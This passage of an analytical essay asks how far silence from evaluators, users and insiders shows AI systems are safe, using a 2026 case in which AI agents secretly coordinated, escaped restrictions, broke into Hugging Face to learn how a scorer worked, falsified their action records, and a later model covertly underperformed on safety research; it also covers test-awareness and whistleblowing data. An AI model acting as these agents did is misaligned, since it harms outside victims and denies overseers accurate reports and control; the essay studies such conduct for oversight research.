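The second condition is mostly unmet. For vaccines, Miller and colleagues could compare voluntary reports with a fuller set of medical records. Outsiders have no such second record for AI agents, and laws requiring companies to report incidents are still new. A company could estimate the share of misbehaviour its own monitors catch by planting known examples among its agents' records and counting how many are flagged. There is also little time for slow harms to appear. METR published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September AISI was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. A harm that took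 six months to show up, as Guillain–Barré syndrome did in the simulations, might not appear until most users had moved to another model.

Some kinds of harm are easier to recognise than others. A break-in by AI agents at another company's servers resembles the vaccine clots, because it is strange, sudden and easy to trace once the victim notices. Many people were alert to such attacks in late 2026, so several months without a report of another would be some evidence that none had succeeded on a large scale. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice, or makes its users a little more dependent on it, resembles Vioxx, because each case would look like bad luck or human weakness and no user could report it as the model's doing. For harms like these, the absence of reports from a million users may be weaker evidence than one trial with a control group.

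## AI dangers that existed while outsiders knew nothing

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, but the behaviour that led to it had begun inside OpenAI two months earlier, and the public didn't hear about that behaviour until after the attack. The companies and investigators involved have since published an unusually full record, so we can check three of the five premises against a real case: whether anyone was looking where the danger was, whether they noticed it, and whether the news arrived in time.

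### Who knew what, and when

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the early dates from a talk OpenAI staff gave at a security conference. The company began training an experimental model on 7 May 2026. Many copies worked as agents on separate tasks, and most were not supposed to have any contact with one another. On 8 May, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent with an impossible task tried to get round its restrictions and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in an internal software store, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an unplanned message board.

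By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 11 June OpenAI began training a second model, which was designed to be highly persistent and later led the attack.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board during a test of hacking skill, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded and disabled the software store. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI revoked their access, closed the weakness they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the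 problem. By the following day the agents had built a new message board by a different method.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the wider implications "were not yet understood" in early July. The leaders in charge of the July response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in use in May and responders had identified it in June. When OpenAI knew has no simple answer, because several people had each seen part of the problem and apparently nobody had put the parts together.

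Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, told the public that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model the system used.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its responsibility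 the next day.

On 18 July, OpenAI had not said that its model was involved because it did not know. A reader who suspected an OpenAI model might have wrongly ruled it out, assuming that OpenAI would have said so by then because concealing such a thing would be reckless, as indeed it would have been.

The acknowledgement made this slightly less clear. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the activity on its own network. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the company did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

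The first public alarm about the attack came from the victim. No evaluator or whistleblower had publicly warned about these agents, although some employees had seen early signs. The agents could also have alerted someone, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI about the unauthorised coordination, and none did.

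METR warned about rogue deployments in May, and an outsider who took that warning seriously would have thought something like this more likely by July. But METR's assessment period had ended in March, before OpenAI began training either model, so its report could describe the kind of danger but not the model, the month or the victim.

### What came out afterwards

On 28 July OpenAI updated its acknowledgement to say that it had found "a small number" of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, and nothing else as severe. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

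OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August, along with the independent investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the training incidents in May and how OpenAI had responded. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for most of what the company saw before July. There is some reason to trust OpenAI on this point, because it admits in the report, to its own discredit, that earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

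The August reports still left out a good deal. In early September, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) described more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had left on a German programming wiki in May and June. The agents had apparently been coordinating there, and their activity went undetected until late August. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the episode after weeks of silence.

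About a week later, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two accounts at Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him saying that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. That is possible but unproven, since neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the May probing was part of the July incident or led to a breach. OpenAI said its August report had already disclosed the event, though researchers thought the probing went beyond what the report described.

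The same story reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees realised this only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found it. By then, the company had already begun a large investigation with outside security experts.

| What happened | Began | Became public | Who made it public | Approximate delay |
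|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in | 11 July | 21 July | OpenAI | 10 days |
| Message board inside OpenAI | 12 May | 5 August | OpenAI | 12 weeks |
| Edits to the German wiki | May | Early September | Outside researchers | 3 to 4 months |
| Probing of Hugging Face from hijacked accounts | 13 May | Mid-September | An outside researcher | 4 months |

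The delay seems to depend heavily on who was in a position to notice. Hugging Face, a technology company that uses AI models to search its security records for suspicious activity, discovered the attack while it was still going on or very soon after. The wiki was dormant, so thousands of edits could pile up unread. The message board had no outside victim, and without the break-in OpenAI might never have had to discuss the board in public.

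### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps included escaping test environments, bypassing safeguards and hijacking websites. Many of the incidents were not yet public, and Mills's sources thought the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

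The number is less alarming than it looks. Some of the incidents occurred in red-teaming, where a company deliberately tries to make its models misbehave. The count includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Companies also run their models through hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. If models did something problematic in 5% of 400,000 runs, there would be 20,000 incidents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. But those were adversarial tests with tasks it could not complete without escaping, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

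Outsiders cannot estimate the risk from the count without knowing how many runs the companies examined and how many of those took place in ordinary use. The count is better evidence about disclosure. The companies had evidently collected far more cases than the dozen or so the public had heard of, and an outsider in August who thought the known incidents were a nearly complete list was badly mistaken. However, OpenAI's claim in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack has so far held up. In late September its chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the attack the most severe incident the company had seen.

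People inside the industry disagree about what to expect next. Some at OpenAI regard the attack as a one-off, because the test was unusual, the model was unreleased and the company has since improved its controls. Other executives and safety researchers told Mills they had limited confidence that companies could prevent every kind of problematic behaviour, since the models often get past safeguards in ways no human had thought of.

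### Models that nobody outside has seen

METR's June summary covered GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents took part in the attack, but the persistent internal model carried out most of it. OpenAI never intended to release that model, and only a few of its staff used it. Even a perfect evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could have missed the main source of the danger.

An evaluator's silence about a model it has never examined is not evidence of whether the model is dangerous. The public's silence doesn't help either when a model is used only inside the company that built it, because only a few dozen or a few hundred people, all of them employees, could report a problem. Far more people could have reported one with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR judged partly by the lack of public reports.

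Legal oversight may have the same gap. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames.

Testing internal models before their first serious use would close part of this gap, but the first misbehaviour in May happened while the model was still in training. A model in training changes from week to week, so there is no finished version to hand to an evaluator. The evaluator would have to work inside the company and watch the training itself, as METR and Apollo Research have begun to do at OpenAI under the agreements of November 2026.

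### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator with full access can still see nothing wrong if a model behaves better when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) found that models were less likely to act covertly when they were more aware of being tested. In 2026, the UK institute replayed the July test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They may have been better behaved, better at spotting the test, or both.

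The damage this does to silence depends on whether more testing can repair it. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 5% of the runs in which it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 100 test runs, it would behave well in all of them only 0.6% of the time. If it recognises each run with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance of 100 clean runs rises to:

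(1 − 0.2 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An evaluator can fix that by running about five times as many tests. But recognition may depend on something all the runs share, such as an artificial-looking file system. If there is an 80% chance that the model recognizes the whole set-up as a test, a dangerous model has at least an 80% chance of passing, however many runs there are. Assuming that safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio of the evaluator's silence is then at least 0.8, so silence can't lower a 20% prior probability of danger below about 17%.

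The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were taking a test and behaved badly anyway, because they wanted a passing score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to generate correct answers without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject such answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Recognising a test can therefore encourage misconduct as well as suppress it, so an evaluator can't assume that a model always behaves better in tests than it does elsewhere.

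Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. This matters for premise 2 because evaluators depend on such records. However, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, and they did little to disguise their written reasoning, even where it openly described the cheating. Investigators could therefore use it to reconstruct much of what had happened. A model that also concealed its reasoning would be far harder to investigate.

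### Out-of-date findings and missing tests

An assessment describes a system as it was when it was examined. METR's May risk report appeared twelve days after OpenAI began the training run in which the trouble started, and covered none of it. By the time Wijk and colleagues published, OpenAI had shut down the main model they were writing about. These delays were not unreasonable, since careful work takes time, but neither report could be relied on to describe what was running on the day it was published.

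OpenAI's own conclusions went out of date faster. On 7 July its staff had good reason to think they had dealt with the agents' access to the software store, but by the evening of 8 July the agents had found another route. They had kept none of their old access, so checking that the first fix still held would not have revealed the new route.

Other dangers have no test that could detect them. The test OpenAI was running in July measured how well a model could exploit flaws in software. It was not designed to detect whether agents that should have been isolated would discover each other, divide up the work and recruit newcomers. After the attack, OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its automated monitors for this behaviour, then ran them over its old records. The records showed that unauthorised communication between agents had been increasing during a training run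 that contributed to the main model. OpenAI had this evidence at the time, but its monitors were not yet good enough to find it.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposals for letting outside investigators search for such behaviour themselves. Investigators could run automated classifiers over a company's training data to find out, for example, how often similar incidents had occurred during training. They could also remove parts of the data in experiments to see which parts had caused the behaviour. These methods would help most with dangers that somebody has already thought to look for, because a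 classifier detects only the kind of behaviour it was built to detect, such as the use of unauthorised message boards.

### How long an incident can stay hidden

Still, the incidents did become public. The slowest in the table took about four months to come out. The victim, the developer, volunteer researchers and journalists all helped expose them, each looking in different places for different reasons. The agents had left traces on public websites, where anyone could find them long afterwards, and by September several groups were searching for more. To hide a large attack on outsiders for years, a company would have to rely on no victim noticing it and nobody reading the traces.

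Silence is some evidence that no incident has occurred, if enough time has passed. Suppose half of incidents become public within three months of starting, half of the remainder in the next three months, and so on, and that there are no false alarms. A reader who begins with a 20% probability that an incident has just occurred should lower it to about 17% after one month of silence, 11% after three months, 6% after six and under 2% after a year.

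These figures are probably too reassuring, because they are based on incidents that came to light. As with the drugs that regulators withdrew, nobody can list the cases that remain undiscovered. The sample also excludes long delays. An incident from May 2026 that was known by December 2026 had a delay of at most seven months, and one that will take two years to surface isn't in the data yet. If one incident in five never comes out and the rest follow the pattern above, a silent year lowers the 20% to about 6% instead of under 2%, and further silence could never lower it below about 5%.

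Companies also replace their models every few months, so by the time a year of silence about one model has become fairly good evidence, its successor is still too new for silence about it to mean much.

Given the record, it is least likely that a long series of large, noticeable attacks on capable organisations has stayed entirely secret. The record is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that stays inside a company or affects people who don't check their systems.

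### Harms that are fast or can't be undone

Even if every incident became public within weeks, a harm that takes hours could be over before outsiders learned of it. The agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several of them in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's security alert came six days after the attack had ended. Under the disclosure pattern assumed above, a day without a disclosure lowers the probability of an incident only from 20% to 19.9%.

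Early signs of a catastrophe protect people only if somebody recognises them and tells others faster than the danger grows. Smaller incidents preceded this attack: the first attempt to get round restrictions (8 May), the probing of Hugging Face (13 May), the unauthorised internet access (26 May) and the alert (27 June). Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective called the May probing a "clear warning sign" that could have helped prevent the breach. But none of these events was public before the attack, so an outsider who expected smaller incidents to come first would have concluded in early July that there hadn't been any. Insiders knew about some of them and judged them manageable.

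After July the publicity did have an effect. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", shut down the model and tightened its controls. In September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Disclosure worked as it is supposed to because the damage was limited and mostly repairable. Hugging Face rebuilt its servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

Other losses are harder to repair. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Deleting the originals would not remove any copies other people had made. The same would be true of a stolen model that could help people build weapons, or of instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and the consequences would be far worse. Investigators who heard about such a leak four months later could establish how it happened, but nobody could get the information back.

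## How often people who know of wrongdoing speak publicly

Some of OpenAI's staff saw early signs of the agents' misbehaviour in May and June 2026, but none of them warned the public. In other workplaces too, very few people who see wrongdoing tell anyone outside the organisation, though most tell somebody, usually a manager. An employer may therefore know about a problem for years while outsiders hear nothing.

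Figures on whistleblowing often don't separate noticing wrongdoing, reporting it internally, and taking it to a regulator or the public. To interpret silence, an outsider needs the rate for the last step, which is by far the lowest.

### What employees say they do

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports results from surveys of federal employees in 1992 and 2010. More than 40,000 people answered the 2010 survey, 58% of those the Board approached. Of these, 11.1% said that in the previous 12 months they had personally observed, or had direct evidence of, "illegal or wasteful activities" involving their agency, down from 17.7% in 1992. The Board then asked the people who had seen something whom they had told, and allowed several answers.

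| Whom they told (2010) | Share of those who saw wrongdoing |
|---|---|
| Did not report it | 35.0% |
| A co-worker | 35.9% |
| Their immediate supervisor | 33.4% |
| A higher-level supervisor | 19.9% |
| The agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) | 5.1% |
| A member of Congress or congressional staff | 1.8% |
| A law enforcement official | 1.5% |
| The news media | 0.6% |
| An advocacy group outside government | 0.6% |

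The 65% who told someone may include people who told only a friend or a colleague. The 0.6% who went to the news media were perhaps 30 respondents. Other reports may have reached the public later, for instance through Congress.

Business surveys show a similar pattern. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) reports that 45% of US employees had observed misconduct in the previous year, and that 65% of those had reported it. Only 18% of the people who reported it ever told anyone outside the company, and most of them had tried inside first. So of 1,000 employees, 450 saw misconduct, about 290 reported it and about 50 told someone outside the company. These outside reports include those made to regulators and police, so the number who went public must be smaller.

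The Center, now called the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, asked 75,495 employees in 42 countries about 26 specific kinds of misconduct for its *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023). In the median country, 65% had observed at least one kind in the past year, and 72% of those had reported it. Jaeger notes that the 72% combines internal and external reports, so it is weak evidence of how often outsiders hear of misconduct.

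The increase from 45% to 65% between the two surveys does not show that misconduct rose, because the second survey covered many more countries and gave employees a list of specific acts. A list tends to produce higher figures because people often fail to recognise misconduct when they see it. In the 2011 data, the share of employees who said they had observed "misconduct" was less than half the share who had witnessed at least one of the acts the researchers named. The reporting rate also fell, from 65% to 52%, when the researchers counted the acts on their list instead of the ones employees themselves considered wrong.

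### Fear and futility

Many people who report wrongdoing say they face retaliation. In 2010, 36% of U.S. federal employees who thought their agency had identified them as the source of a report said management had punished or threatened them, almost the same share as in 1992. In American businesses, 44% of those who reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 22% in 2013, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). The global median in 2023 was 46%. These figures reflect what employees perceived, and the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board notes that the law defines retaliation more narrowly than many employees do.

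Fear seems to keep people quiet. In the 2011 business survey, 74% of those who felt able to question management without retaliation had reported the misconduct they saw, compared with 51% of those who feared retaliation. But the belief that reporting won't help may matter more. In a 2005 Ethics Resource Center survey, 59% of people who had not reported misconduct said no corrective action would have followed, and 46% said they feared retaliation. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a similar result from the Board's 1983 survey, in which 53% of silent employees thought nothing would be done and 37% feared reprisal.

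Employees who are not afraid to speak may still keep quiet about a serious danger if they believe that nobody will act on a warning. Little information can therefore come out of a company even when nobody has threatened its staff.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Surveys mostly record minor misconduct, and serious wrongdoing might come out more easily. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items on each case to find out who had started the exposure. In about 30% of cases the company itself did, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Other people or organizations started it in the remaining 152 cases.

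| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | 7% |

Stock analysts, lawyers and shareholders accounted for most of the rest. Sherron Watkins became famous as the employee who exposed the energy company Enron, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because the scandal was already emerging when she disclosed what she knew. They may undercount employees, since employees could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists they credit.

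Money made employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, and such fraud is common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the health care cases, compared with 14% of those in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each.

Employees without that prospect had much less to gain. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way.

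### How Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed hidden fraud

A list of exposed frauds can't show how many stayed hidden. To estimate that, researchers need a group of companies in which nearly every fraud came out. The former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen are close to such a group. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, whose accounting problems began to emerge in October 2001. After the scandal, all of these companies had to find a new auditor, who had strong reason to check their accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers were also searching Andersen's former clients for similar frauds.

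*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares Andersen's former clients with other large companies. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny that followed could not have deterred misconduct already under way.

Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. Then the share of fraud that comes out under normal scrutiny is:

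detection rate = exposed share at other companies ÷ exposed share at Andersen's former clients

The published results imply that about 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%) had to correct their accounts for reasons other than clerical error. The ratio of the second percentage to the first is 0.34. The same ratio for frauds that auditors exposed was 0.29, though from only 21 cases. Pooling the two, Dyck and colleagues put the detection rate at 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Broader measures gave higher rates, 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions.

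The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups is plausible. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or its likelihood, and from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the groups showed no statistically significant difference. The assumption that scrutiny caught everything is surely too strong, but if some fraud at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden, the true detection rate is even lower than one third. Most of the misconduct also remained alleged, since companies usually settle before a court decides whether they meant to deceive.

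The same paper estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. An investor who starts from that figure and hears no allegation about a company should lower it only to about 7%, because the likelihood ratio of silence is at least 0.67.

She learns even less from the silence of the company's employees alone. Employees started the exposure of about 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If known frauds are a third of the total, employees publicly exposed about 4% of all frauds. That figure is rough because it combines two studies that define fraud differently, but it would put the likelihood ratio of employees' silence at around 0.96.

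### Thirty people who spoke

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and studied each case in detail. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, at least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. At least four received death threats.

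These percentages describe people who spoke. To find out how often people speak, a researcher would also have to count everyone who knew and kept quiet. The 30 stories would read the same whether 60 people had known about the wrongdoing, in which case half of them spoke, or 30,000 had, in which case one in a thousand did. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish.

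The 30 whistleblowers in the sample also differ from ordinary ones. Half of them first reported to someone outside the organisation, whereas only 3% of first reports in the 2011 business survey went outside. A person whose manager fixes the problem is unlikely to end up on a list of famous whistleblowers. Selecting for fame probably inflates the retaliation figure too, because a ruined career makes a better news story. However, Dyck and colleagues argue that people who speak tend to be those who expected to suffer less for it, so their silent colleagues may have feared worse consequences than any in the record.

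The case studies are more useful on timing. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of those first reports were internal. By their last report, at least 83% had reported externally. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end typically lasted about three years. Even people who eventually go public may first spend a long time trying to solve the problem internally.

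### "Somebody would have talked"

People often dismiss an alleged secret because so many people would have had to keep it. The physicist David Robert Grimes modeled this argument in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He estimated how readily real secrets had leaked and concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. Schneier on Security's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* reports his estimates that a faked moon landing would have come out in 3.7 years and a suppressed cure for cancer in 3.2.

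Grimes restates the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Each of N people who know the secret has a small chance p of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, and a single leak is enough to expose it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is:

Φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If N stays constant, the chance that the secret has come out after t years is:

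L = 1 − e^(−Φt)

The second step is slightly wrong, because it treats Φ as a rate when it is a probability. Φ can't exceed 1 however many people know, so the model always gives a secret at least a 37% chance of surviving its first year. This overstates the chance of secrecy when N is large, but hardly matters when leaks are rare. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), readers found a different fault, in the equations for a changing number of conspirators, and one called the model's input values "completely unsupportable". Grimes published a correction within weeks and said that his conclusions stood.

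The more serious problem is the inputs, which Grimes took from three exposed secrets: the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis essentially untreated, and misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that all three secrets came out, and nobody can list the ones that didn't. He also objects that the three cases had little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their work in medical journals.

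Grimes also counted whole workforces as if everyone in them knew the secret. For the moon landing, he used NASA's peak employment of 411,000. Hagen thinks a hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth, and the model is extremely sensitive to this number. Grimes estimated that a secret kept by 411,000 people would come out in 3.7 years. If "come out" means a 95% chance of exposure, this implies that each person has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of leaking per year. At that rate, 300 people would have an even chance of keeping the secret for more than 500 years.

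That result is absurd because the estimated leak rate is an average that includes thousands of employees who had nothing to leak. The few who know the secret must talk at a much higher rate than one in 250,000. Counting uninvolved staff makes the estimate too low, but choosing only exposed secrets makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The argument that somebody would have talked is still sound in some cases. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes a test from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. If a supposed conspiracy is defectible and nobody talks for years, that is good evidence that it doesn't exist. For the moon landing, Hagen takes a better argument from the sociologist Ted Goertzel than the number of NASA employees who would have had to stay silent. Soviet astronomers tracked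 the flight and would have been delighted to expose a fake.

Someone may also talk without being widely believed. Hagen's examples include Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury accepted his story, but the government dismissed it and the press paid little attention. Hagen claims only that a confession rarely settles such a question, not that Jowers was telling the truth. An outsider therefore can't conclude that nobody has spoken just because they haven't heard a convincing account.

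### Five hundred silent insiders

Suppose that 500 insiders know about a danger and that each has an independent 1% chance of speaking publicly in a year. The chance that all of them stay silent is:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If nobody would raise a false alarm, this probability that everyone would stay silent about a real danger is also the likelihood ratio of their silence. It would lower a 20% prior probability of danger to under 0.2%.

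But insiders at the same organisation are rarely independent. They may have signed the same confidentiality agreement, heard the same reassurance from a manager they trust, or each assumed that a colleague would speak. In the 2005 survey, 24% of people who had not reported misconduct gave that last reason. Suppose there is an even chance that some shared cause cuts each person's chance of speaking to 0.1%. Then the chance that all 500 stay silent is:

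½ × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 31%

The 20% prior now falls only to about 7%. Nearly all of the 31% comes from the second term, so the outsider most needs to know whether such a cause exists.

| Number of insiders who know | All silent for a year, if independent | All silent for a year, with an even chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 64% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 31% |
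| 2,000 | Almost 0% | 7% |

A second year of silence is weaker evidence against the danger than the first. If the danger is real and all 500 have been silent for a year, there is a 99% chance that the shared cause is present. They then have about a 60% chance of staying silent through a second year, compared with 31% for the first.

The 1% is an assumption, but it is close to the rate in the federal survey, where 0.6% of those who had seen wrongdoing told the news media. At that rate, there is a 5% probability that 500 independent insiders would all stay silent. The number of people who know is often harder to estimate than the rate at which they speak. A company may employ thousands of people, but only a few of OpenAI's staff used the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If only 20 people know, their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, even if they are independent and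 free to speak.

### Dangers that break no rule

These rates all concern wrongdoing, most of which was neither deadly nor hard to recognise. When asked in 2010 about the most serious wrongdoing they had seen, 39% of the federal employees who had observed any named waste from a badly managed programme, and only 4.6% named a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

An insider has less to report when a risk is lawful and uncertain. An engineer might think there is a one in ten chance that her company's next model will learn to deceive its monitors. She has seen no forged document or victim, and the company may be following every applicable rule. If she tells her manager, he could sincerely reply that the same evidence suggests to him a chance of one in a thousand. A journalist can check a claim of fraud against the accounts, but could do little with her estimate.

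Rewards also depend on someone having broken a rule. A whistleblower who reports fraud to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the penalty, but without a violation there is no penalty to share. Beri and Baker warn that violations of AI regulation may not be clear-cut. Before anyone has used a system, an employee may struggle to tell whether she has reasonable cause to believe it is high-risk.

The scale of a danger could instead make people more willing to speak out. In the 2011 business survey, 76% of employees said they would go outside the company if keeping quiet might cause harm to people, and federal employees told the Board that saving lives mattered more to them than punishment or reward. But these questions were hypothetical, and people are braver in hypothetical situations than in real ones. The questions also assume that the employee knows harm is likely. If she is unsure, the same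 concern for others could make her hesitate to alarm the public over nothing.

None of these surveys measures how much the lack of a clear breach reduces the chance that someone speaks. If it cut each insider's chance from 1% to 0.1%, there would be a 61% chance that all 500 stayed silent for a year, and their silence would lower a 20% prior only to 13%.

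## Whether AI company staff are free and willing to warn

AI companies employ most of the people who could notice a lawful but serious danger in an unreleased model. Whether outsiders hear of it depends on the fourth premise, that someone who is alarmed is free and willing to speak. Until 2024, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that speaking out could cost its employees a lot of money.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

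When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down when the press covered the dispute. According to The Information, OpenAI has since removed the policy that required departing staff to sign to keep their equity.

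Suppose an outsider in 2023 was reassured that few former OpenAI employees had criticised its safety. Suppose also that ten people had left knowing of a serious danger, and that each had a 30% chance of speaking if free to, but only a 3% chance if they would lose their shares. All ten would stay silent 3% of the time if they were free and 74% of the time if they were not. Ignoring false alarms, silence should lower a 20% prior probability of such a danger to under 1% in the first case, but only to about 16% in the second. The outsider would have wrongly assumed the first case, because almost nobody outside the company knew about the agreements that put departing employees' shares at risk if they spoke.

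In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal. Their main request was for an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. This request is quoted in *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

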